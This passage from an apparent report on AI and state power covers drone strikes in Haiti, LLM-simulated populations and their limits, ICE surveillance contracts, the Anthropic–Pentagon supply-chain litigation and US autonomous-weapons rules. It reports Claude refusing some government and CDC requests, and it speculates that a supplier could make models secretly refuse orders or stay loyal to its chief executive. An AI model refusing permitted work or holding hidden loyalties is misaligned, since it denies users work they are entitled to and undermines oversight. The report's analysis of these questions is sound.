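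Children and people who weren't gang members account for 60, or about 5%, of the drone deaths in Human Rights Watch's count. *Most Victims of Haiti’s Drone Strikes are Innocent Civilians*, an article on the Canada-Haiti Information Project's advocacy site, rejects that share as far too low. The estimate depends heavily on who decides which of the dead were gang members. UN staff found that more than 16% of the victims of all security operations from July to September 2026 had no association with gangs, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026). That figure includes ground operations, so it doesn't settle the dispute about drones.

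The campaign has had mixed results and, as in Ukraine, drones can't hold cleared ground. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), a summary from the UN office in the country, says security operations helped limit gang activity in some districts, such as Delmas, between April and June. Over the next three months, gangs gradually returned to other districts that security forces had cleared earlier in the year.

Human Rights Watch knows of no other law enforcement campaign that has repeatedly used quadcopters armed with explosives. Governments fighting civil wars have used larger drones on their own territory. In January 2022, an Ethiopian government drone bombed a school compound where displaced families were sheltering in Dedebit, in the Tigray region, killing at least 57 civilians. Bomb fragments suggested the drone was a TB2, which a crew flies by remote control. The UN human rights office counted at least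 108 civilian deaths from air strikes in Tigray in the first half of that month.

### Drones that only watch

Police use unarmed drones much more widely. In Chula Vista, California, officers have sent them to emergency calls since 2018, with a pilot watching the video remotely. US Customs and Border Protection has also flown Predators, which are larger drones, over protests. It sent one over Minneapolis in May 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, and flew more over Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. The agency said the Los Angeles flights were for officers' safety and that it was not monitoring lawful protest.

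People controlled these aircraft, and there is no public evidence that AI chose whom they followed. But officers can keep the video after it has served its original purpose, and software can later search it for a particular car, or match a face if the picture is sharp enough. Automating this search saves far more labour than automating the pilot, because one flight can provide information about thousands of people whom no officer had time to watch.

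### Building a population out of interviews

Cameras record what people do in public, and a simulated population is supposed to add estimates of what they think or how they would react to something that hasn't happened yet.

Developers first write a profile of each person, using census data, survey answers or an interview. They then instruct a language model to answer questions as that person would. If simulated person *i* answers yes, *yᵢ* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The estimated share of the population that would say yes is

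Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where the weight *wᵢ* corrects for groups that are too large or too small in the sample. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes this approach, in which every real survey respondent has a "digital twin".

The best-known test is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and asked it the survey questions.

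An early version of the study reported that the simulated people matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The model gave the same answer as the participant 60.4% of the time when given only demographic details, and 72.8% of the time when given the interview and other survey answers. The participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

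The model's accuracy of 72.8% is 92% of people's own consistency, which was 79.5%. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time, which scores 75% on the same measure, so much of the 92% comes from questions on which most people agree. The interviews and surveys still clearly helped. The model covered about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency, which is a better comparison than the 92%.

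A government could easily afford this, since participants received $60 each, or about $63,000 in total. The government could also skip the interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and needs no individual records. The system was tested on new questions from survey families it had trained on, and about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. It did slightly better than a simple statistical model based on demographics, which needed changes to 5.1%.

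### Too alike and out of date

Simulated people tend to resemble one another more than real people do. In Park's study, the spread of their answers was 70% of the real spread when they were built from demographic details alone, and 87% when they were built from interviews and surveys. This matters to a ruler worried about unrest because protests usually begin with the angriest people rather than the average citizen.

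Suppose anger follows a bell curve and people protest when theirs is more than two standard deviations above average. In a city of a million, about 23,000 people would protest. A simulation with 87% of the real standard deviation would predict about 11,000, and one with 70% would predict about 2,100, even if both got the average right. Survey answers don't directly measure anger, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

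*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. The correlation between the twins' responses and those of the people they imitated averaged only 0.20. On a separate measure of accuracy, twins with these long profiles did no better than twins given 14 demographic facts. For estimating averages, the twins were about as useful as asking ten real people.

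Park and colleagues got better results partly because they tested questions closer to what participants had already discussed. In their games with real money, detailed profiles didn't help at all, and the simulated players behaved more like calculating profit-seekers than the real ones did. Interviews may poorly predict what people do when they have something to lose, and people who join a protest can lose a lot.

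Simulations also become outdated as events change public opinion. In January 2026, 37% of American adults approved of President Trump's performance, and by April 34% did. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that its simulated public gave 46% both times. The simulation estimated Democrats' views well, but in April it put approval among Republicans at 88% when the real figure was 69%. A president relying on it would have missed the loss of his own supporters, probably the change he would most want to know about.

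Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that simulated results were wrong by an average of 12 percentage points across three surveys. Errors were larger for Black adults, people without a college education and people who rarely use the internet. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a similar result from Singapore, where a simulation was much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44 than for young Chinese men. A government using these simulations may therefore get the least accurate information about the people it has treated worst, unless it collects better data on them.

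The choice of AI model can greatly change the results of a simulated poll. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 estimated that 70% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going, close to the real 69%, while GPT-5.1 estimated 100%. But GPT-5.1 was far more accurate than Claude on whether the country's big problems have clear solutions, so Pew could not have picked the better model in advance.

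Adding more simulated people, such as the 500 million personas in *S²-MAS* (2026), only repeats the model's mistakes. For example, in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026), treating answers from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, as real survey responses produced margins of error that contained the true value in only 3% of cases.

### Testing messages

The evidence for simulating populations is strongest for comparing messages. A government could write fifty versions of a speech defending a new tax, test each one on simulated citizens and broadcast the version they rate highest. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did.

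Park and colleagues ran five experiments on real and simulated participants. The simulations ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, but their typical estimate was about five times too large. One experiment had almost no effect on people, yet simulations given only demographics predicted a significant effect in one direction, and simulations given survey answers predicted a significant effect in the opposite direction. Five experiments are too few to show how often this happens. For now, a propagandist could reasonably use simulation to discard weak messages, but would still need to test the best few on real people.

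*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that simulated publics could help people test manipulative messages on a large scale. Albergotti (2024), in *No people, no problem*, reported that the company Aaru had already sold simulated polls to election campaigns and that one campaign in California was relying mainly on them. Aaru said it had predicted the result of a New York primary to within 371 votes. One success chosen by the seller is weak evidence that the polls are accurate, since a company that forecasts many elections will get some nearly right by luck.

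A government could also present simulated opinion as real. Pew Research Center's *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (2026) describes American polls that surveyed no humans, and others that somebody made up. Such a poll could be politically useful even if it were wildly inaccurate, because citizens, like officers in a coup, may comply if they believe everyone else supports the president.

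### Predicting unrest

Nobody has publicly shown that a simulated population can predict a real uprising. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) used language models to simulate a public emergency, but warned that the simulated people became more alike in long runs, and that a model might reproduce a real event from its training data. A simulation of a famous past revolution could therefore look accurate because the revolution's outcome was in the training data.

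Programs that analyse what real people write have a better record. From November 2012, an American research project called EMBERS used tweets, news and economic data to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries, and outside evaluators checked the forecasts. EMBERS correctly forecast the rise and fall of Brazil's protests in June 2013. But people who organise protests openly have to announce them, so EMBERS could often detect plans that already existed. A simulation would have to predict that people would make such plans.

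The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why this is so hard. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others have started. One needs nobody else, the next needs one person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the first person riots alone.

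The two crowds are almost identical, and no survey could distinguish them. A simulation that was 99% accurate about individuals could still be completely wrong about the crowd. It might be better at estimating which cities are generally discontented, because small errors can cancel out in such estimates, but that would do little to help police predict what will happen on a particular day.

### What frightened people tell a ruler

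Citizens who fear punishment hide their opposition, so the more a ruler frightens people, the less he knows about how many of them support him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. A ruler in this position may spend money on people who already like him or arrest people who were never a threat, and he may still be surprised when a protest shows the discontented how many others agree with them.

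Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) measured the effect in China. When they asked people directly, over 90% expressed support for the Communist Party. They also gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal which ones. Support measured this way was between 50% and 70%.

A simulation built from the direct answers would reproduce the 90% figure. Suppose that 15% of people tell a government interviewer that they oppose the ruler. The true figure is 20% if three-quarters of opponents answer honestly, but 60% if only a quarter do. A simulation with a million digital twins would still produce 15%, because the answers don't show how many opponents lied.

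A language model might sometimes detect the lie. Park and colleagues found that theirs could infer answers that participants never stated, for example that a full-time student probably has no boss. A model might similarly infer that a man whose brother is in prison dislikes the government, whatever he tells the interviewer. But nobody could check these inferences, because frightened people don't give honest answers. The officials who build the simulation may also be afraid of the ruler and adjust it until it produces the results he wants.

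Surveillance does more than simulation to ease the dilemma, because it records behaviour as well as professed opinions. Xu (2021) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that digital surveillance lets a dictator find his most committed opponents and arrest them, so he has less need to buy the whole population's goodwill. Chinese counties that adopted such systems arrested more activists and spent less on public services. If that finding applies more widely, surveillance can weaken the bargain in which rulers give people benefits to keep them quiet.

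People who know they are being watched also change what they do. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) studied 13.2 billion posts on the Chinese platform Weibo from 2009 to 2013. Millions of these posts discussed protests and helped predict where they would occur. The state could learn this only because it let people write fairly freely. If it had punished everyone who complained, it would have lost much of the information. A ruler can use surveillance to help find opponents who act, but he learns less from it about the larger number who stay at home and might join them.

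### Choosing whom to watch

Digital twins would be a poor way for a government to choose which citizens to follow. If the correlation between simulated and real hostility were 0.20, as in the studies by Peng and colleagues, a government that flagged the 10,000 most hostile twins in a population of a million would identify only about 340 of the 10,000 most hostile people, compared with 100 by chance. Over 96% of the people it flagged would not belong to that group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a European study in which twins revealed almost nothing about individuals, even when their totals were accurate.

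Identifying real people works better than simulating them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Such a system can record who came to a protest without having to predict anyone's opinions, and those people may decide not to risk going to the next one.

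There is little good evidence that anyone can predict who will commit a crime. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, says most research shows that nobody can do so with any consistency. Mistakes harm innocent people, which should concern a democratic government, but a repressive one may not mind because wrongful arrests also frighten the neighbours of those arrested.

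### A ban that one official can waive

In September 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Thomson Reuters Special Services, part of the company that owns the Reuters news agency, a contract worth up to $125 million over five years. The work includes monitoring up to one million people or entities, with automated alerts and risk scores, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems*. The proposed sources include court records, social media posts, number plate readings and location data.

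ICE said in its planning documents that it wanted to identify "potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize". It had this aim before the current administration. FedScoop's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* describes an earlier contract with the company CACI that ran from September 2020 to March 2025 and also covered one million people. ICE had committed about $106 million to it. FedScoop also reports that ICE recently retired an AI tool for predicting which noncitizens would try to evade the authorities, but hasn't explained why.

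At full use, ICE's new contract would cost about $25 a year per person covered. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people. ICE's system would collect less intimate information about people, and the price excludes the agents who act on its alerts. Still, a government no longer needs a neighbour or colleague willing to inform on each person it watches.

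Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services* reports that by early December ICE had placed seven orders worth about $27.65 million under the agreement. The public descriptions of these orders mostly read "analytical support", so they don't show how much of the predictive system exists.

ICE belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, whose revised directive on AI also took effect in September. The directive still bans the improper use of AI for "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals", according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. The ban has always covered only improper use, so the department can argue that a particular kind of monitoring is proper. The new version also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans.

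The officer has to consult relevant officials and record the reasons for a waiver. As MeriTalk points out, a waiver can't override a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the privacy and civil rights offices don't review waivers independently, that nobody has to tell Congress or the public, and that waivers never expire. Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reports that the officer has issued one for the ICE contract.

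The directive also changes when a person must oversee an AI system. The January 2025 version required human oversight for any AI that affected people's safety or rights, whereas the new one requires it for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Officials are still not allowed to arrest or search someone solely because of an AI's output. An alert that only flags someone for investigation might fall outside both rules, even if agents would never have looked at that person otherwise.

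An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI is subject to its governance and reporting rules, and that its information office will check any AI in the contract against the directive. The department declined to discuss safeguards against misuse, saying it does not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods". Thomson Reuters said that strict contract terms and strong safeguards govern its products, according to The Week's *ICE is using a major data broker to mine for ‘fraud’*. Before the award, 200 Thomson Reuters employees had asked the company not to renew its work with ICE.

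These answers show that a review process exists, but an outsider can't tell from them whether it has ever stopped anything. The official who can waive the rules also works for the department that wants the data.

### Turning the tools on the government

Citizens can use some of the same tools. Human Rights Watch analysed seven videos of armed drones in Haiti and matched four of them to places in Port-au-Prince. Several showed drones attacking people who posed no visible threat, which is evidence against the claim that the strikes responded to immediate danger. Local groups helped the investigators find victims' relatives, because videos rarely show who the victims were.

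Protesters can film from the air too. In 2016 activists at Standing Rock, in North Dakota, flew small drones to record how police treated people protesting against an oil pipeline. US aviation authorities then restricted flights over the area. Citizens can buy a camera drone for a few hundred dollars, but the government decides who may fly one and can keep flying its own aircraft.

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that AI could also open wargames to academics and citizens. These games typically cost the US government hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and they often stay secret. Outsiders could use language models to play some of the roles and write many different starting scenarios, then test whether an official game ended in war because its designers had assumed it would. One of the essay's three writers worked for the Pentagon contractor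 Scale AI. Language models are unreliable stand-ins for foreign leaders, so a public game would be more useful for exposing a government's assumptions than for predicting an enemy's choices.

Simulating public policy is easier when the rules are already known. PolicyEngine, a non-profit, publishes free software that calculates how a change in taxes or benefits would affect different British and American households. The calculation doesn't depend on predicting anyone's opinions, and a critic can inspect the code and rerun it. Researchers are also trying to simulate opinions, which is harder. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how Canadian adults with different skills would judge their government's AI strategy. An opposition party could do the same for a few dollars and find objections that ministers had overlooked. In a free country, the party can then ask real Canadians whether they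 share those objections, a check that a dictator's advisers don't have.

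## Can an AI company limit what a military does with its systems?

When machines replace soldiers and planners, some of the soldiers' power to refuse passes to the companies that supply the machines. Anthropic tried to use this power in early 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use its language model Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the emails and sworn statements behind the dispute.

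### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

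In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a problem that better models could solve. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and better models would widen that gap.

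Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the American radio station WFMD. The argument was therefore mainly about whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract. Hegseth had already rejected such limits on 9 January, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

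The mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the military's software suppliers, questioned Claude's role in an operation abroad. Press reports identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, but officials later cited the executive's question as a reason to doubt the company.

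On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

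Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Formal notices under two laws followed in early March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the memo justifying one of the notices and called Anthropic "hostile" in it. Two days after the date on that memo, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

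### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses of its systems in classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's published terms also allow all lawful purposes, with some limits. The military may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models in its own cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

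OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's, because Pentagon policy allows some autonomous weapons after review. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, but the clause's wording partly supports his criticism.

### Two laws and two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two laws go to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, but both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if it finds in writing that this is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

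| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
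| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. It later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This left the Pentagon with its distrust of Anthropic, much of which it had based on the company's statements to the press.

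Lin therefore found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that the Pentagon's files contained no discussion of milder measures. She didn't order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In an earlier ruling, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she had written that it "could just stop using Claude". She objected to penalties that went much further, such as Hegseth's ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

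In his majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so openly and with what Katsas called "noble intentions". He noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks for government users. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as he is quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

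Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

The difference between "adversary" and "any person" can explain why the courts disagreed about supply-chain risk. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the wording can't explain why Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas found that it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. They may have differed partly because Lin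 was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts, which attacked the company's ideology.

Katsas's definition of manipulation covers every developer, because every developer decides what its model will refuse. The law still allows exclusion only when it is necessary, but judges are reluctant to overrule a defence secretary on that question. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

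The majority's concern about unexpected refusals has a sound technical basis. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. But tests can miss rare failures. If a model wrongly refuses once in every 10,000 uses, a thousand test prompts have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 prompts. Because this applies to every supplier's model, it is a better reason to have a backup than to ban one company.

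On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the decision changes, the Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still use it.

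### What a contract can control on a classified network

Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Once Claude runs on a classified network, Anthropic can't see what the military asks it, change the model or switch it off. Software on the network scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores either. Anthropic would learn of a forbidden use only from the military, a contractor or a leak. It could then refuse to supply the next version, but the installed one would keep working.

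A contract can still influence people who want to follow it. Military lawyers read the terms, and an officer who doubts an order can point to them. But a contract is unlikely to stop a government that is prepared to break the law. If a president used models that the military had already installed to carry out a coup, the supplier would have no way to intervene. Its refusal can make a difference only before the army comes to depend on those models.

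A refusal trained into the model would work on any network, but it can be based only on the task the model is given. A request to mark tanks in a photograph doesn't show whether a person will check the result or a drone will attack straight away. Matching names to addresses is the same task for a census and for a surveillance programme. Training can block blatant misuse, but it can also block legitimate requests. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the public version. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

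Running a model in the supplier's own cloud, as OpenAI plans to do, gives the supplier more control. OpenAI argues that this also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board. A drone that has lost its radio link does need one, but a model in a distant data centre could still choose the targets before launch.

Competition weakens all these limits, because a government needs only one capable supplier to agree. If four companies could do the work and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. Punishing the first company to refuse probably makes the others less likely to do so. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment.

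Even so, replacing a supplier takes time. Hegseth allowed six months for the change, and the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Refusal could also spread between companies, as it sometimes does between army units. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though their employers kept selling to the Pentagon.

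### Is a supplier's veto a check or another concentration of power?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a programme's money, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two limits are wise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes Katsas as writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

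As an example of that uncertainty, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, a commander under missile attack might have had to wait for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but deciding on exceptions case by case would have given the company a say in individual decisions.

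Anthropic's supporters can answer that a company doesn't overrule an elected government by declining work. The Pentagon remained free to buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. In a self-coup, the threat comes from the elected government itself, and a court may not rule until months later, as in South Korea.

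A company's veto can become a form of concentrated power. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Whether or not he was right, one businessman was able to affect a military operation because he controlled a working network that Ukraine could not quickly replace.

Anthropic had much less power than that. It stated its two limits in advance, had no technical means of enforcing them, and had rivals ready to replace it. The danger would be much greater if one company's models ran most of an army's weapons and the company could shut them down. The company couldn't order an attack, but it could disable a president's forces while leaving a rival's working, or demand favours for keeping the weapons in service. A company that could secretly make its models refuse orders could also secretly make them loyal to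 its chief executive.

A supplier's limits are therefore safest when they are public, apply to every customer and leave the supplier no decisions to make during an operation. Outside inspectors would also have to check that the model contains no undisclosed limits. Congress could write the two limits into law so that they applied whichever company won the contract. The court rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, and they don't settle whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

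## What rules inside a state could keep automated force answerable?

Congress has mostly left the American rules on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which a deputy defence secretary approved in 2023. A later deputy secretary can rewrite the directive, or waive its required review of a particular weapon, without a vote in Congress.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

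The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". There is no agreed definition of "appropriate". Just Security recounts that US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to search a small area for an hour could probably meet the standard by checking beforehand that only enemy vehicles are there.

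The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, but it does not ban any weapon. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator.

Most US autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. An approved weapon needs new approvals if engineers substantially change its algorithms or intended targets.

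Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, if they fire only at objects and not at people. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones, cyberweapons or software that isn't a weapon, so it probably didn't cover the Maven Smart System that officers used in Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would close this gap.

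The directive would do little to stop a president who wanted an obedient force. The reviewers all serve under him, and the deputy secretary can waive their review in cases of urgent military need. The reviewers have to check a weapon's safety, cybersecurity and legality, but not whom it would obey if the president and Congress gave conflicting instructions.

Outsiders also learn little about the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since asked for more information through a provision on notification of waivers in last year's defence act, listed in the legal database AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification gives legislators a chance to object to a waiver, though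 it can't stop one.

### A revision due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

The memorandum bars agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

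Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that weaker reviews could lead to the deaths of American troops or foreign civilians. He also feared that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel American forces. He asked six questions, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, but none about the use of such weapons inside the United States.

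No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the text without publishing it. It has recently left other rules unannounced, including a targeting doctrine the military approved in April, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true, since the doctrine is about future systems and the official was describing current ones.

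### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into a statute, which a president couldn't rewrite alone. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the 2027 defence policy bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository. The bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid it from helping to choose nuclear targets.

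The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Its text would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check the weapons, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

These rules are not yet law. A Senate motion to start debating the bill failed in July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The House passed its own bill. Committee leaders were still negotiating a joint version in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January.

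Failure might only delay the rules, because Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the committee largely copied, is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control. But Trump could veto what the committee produces, and Democrats will be far from the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

### Do the laws on troops cover machines?

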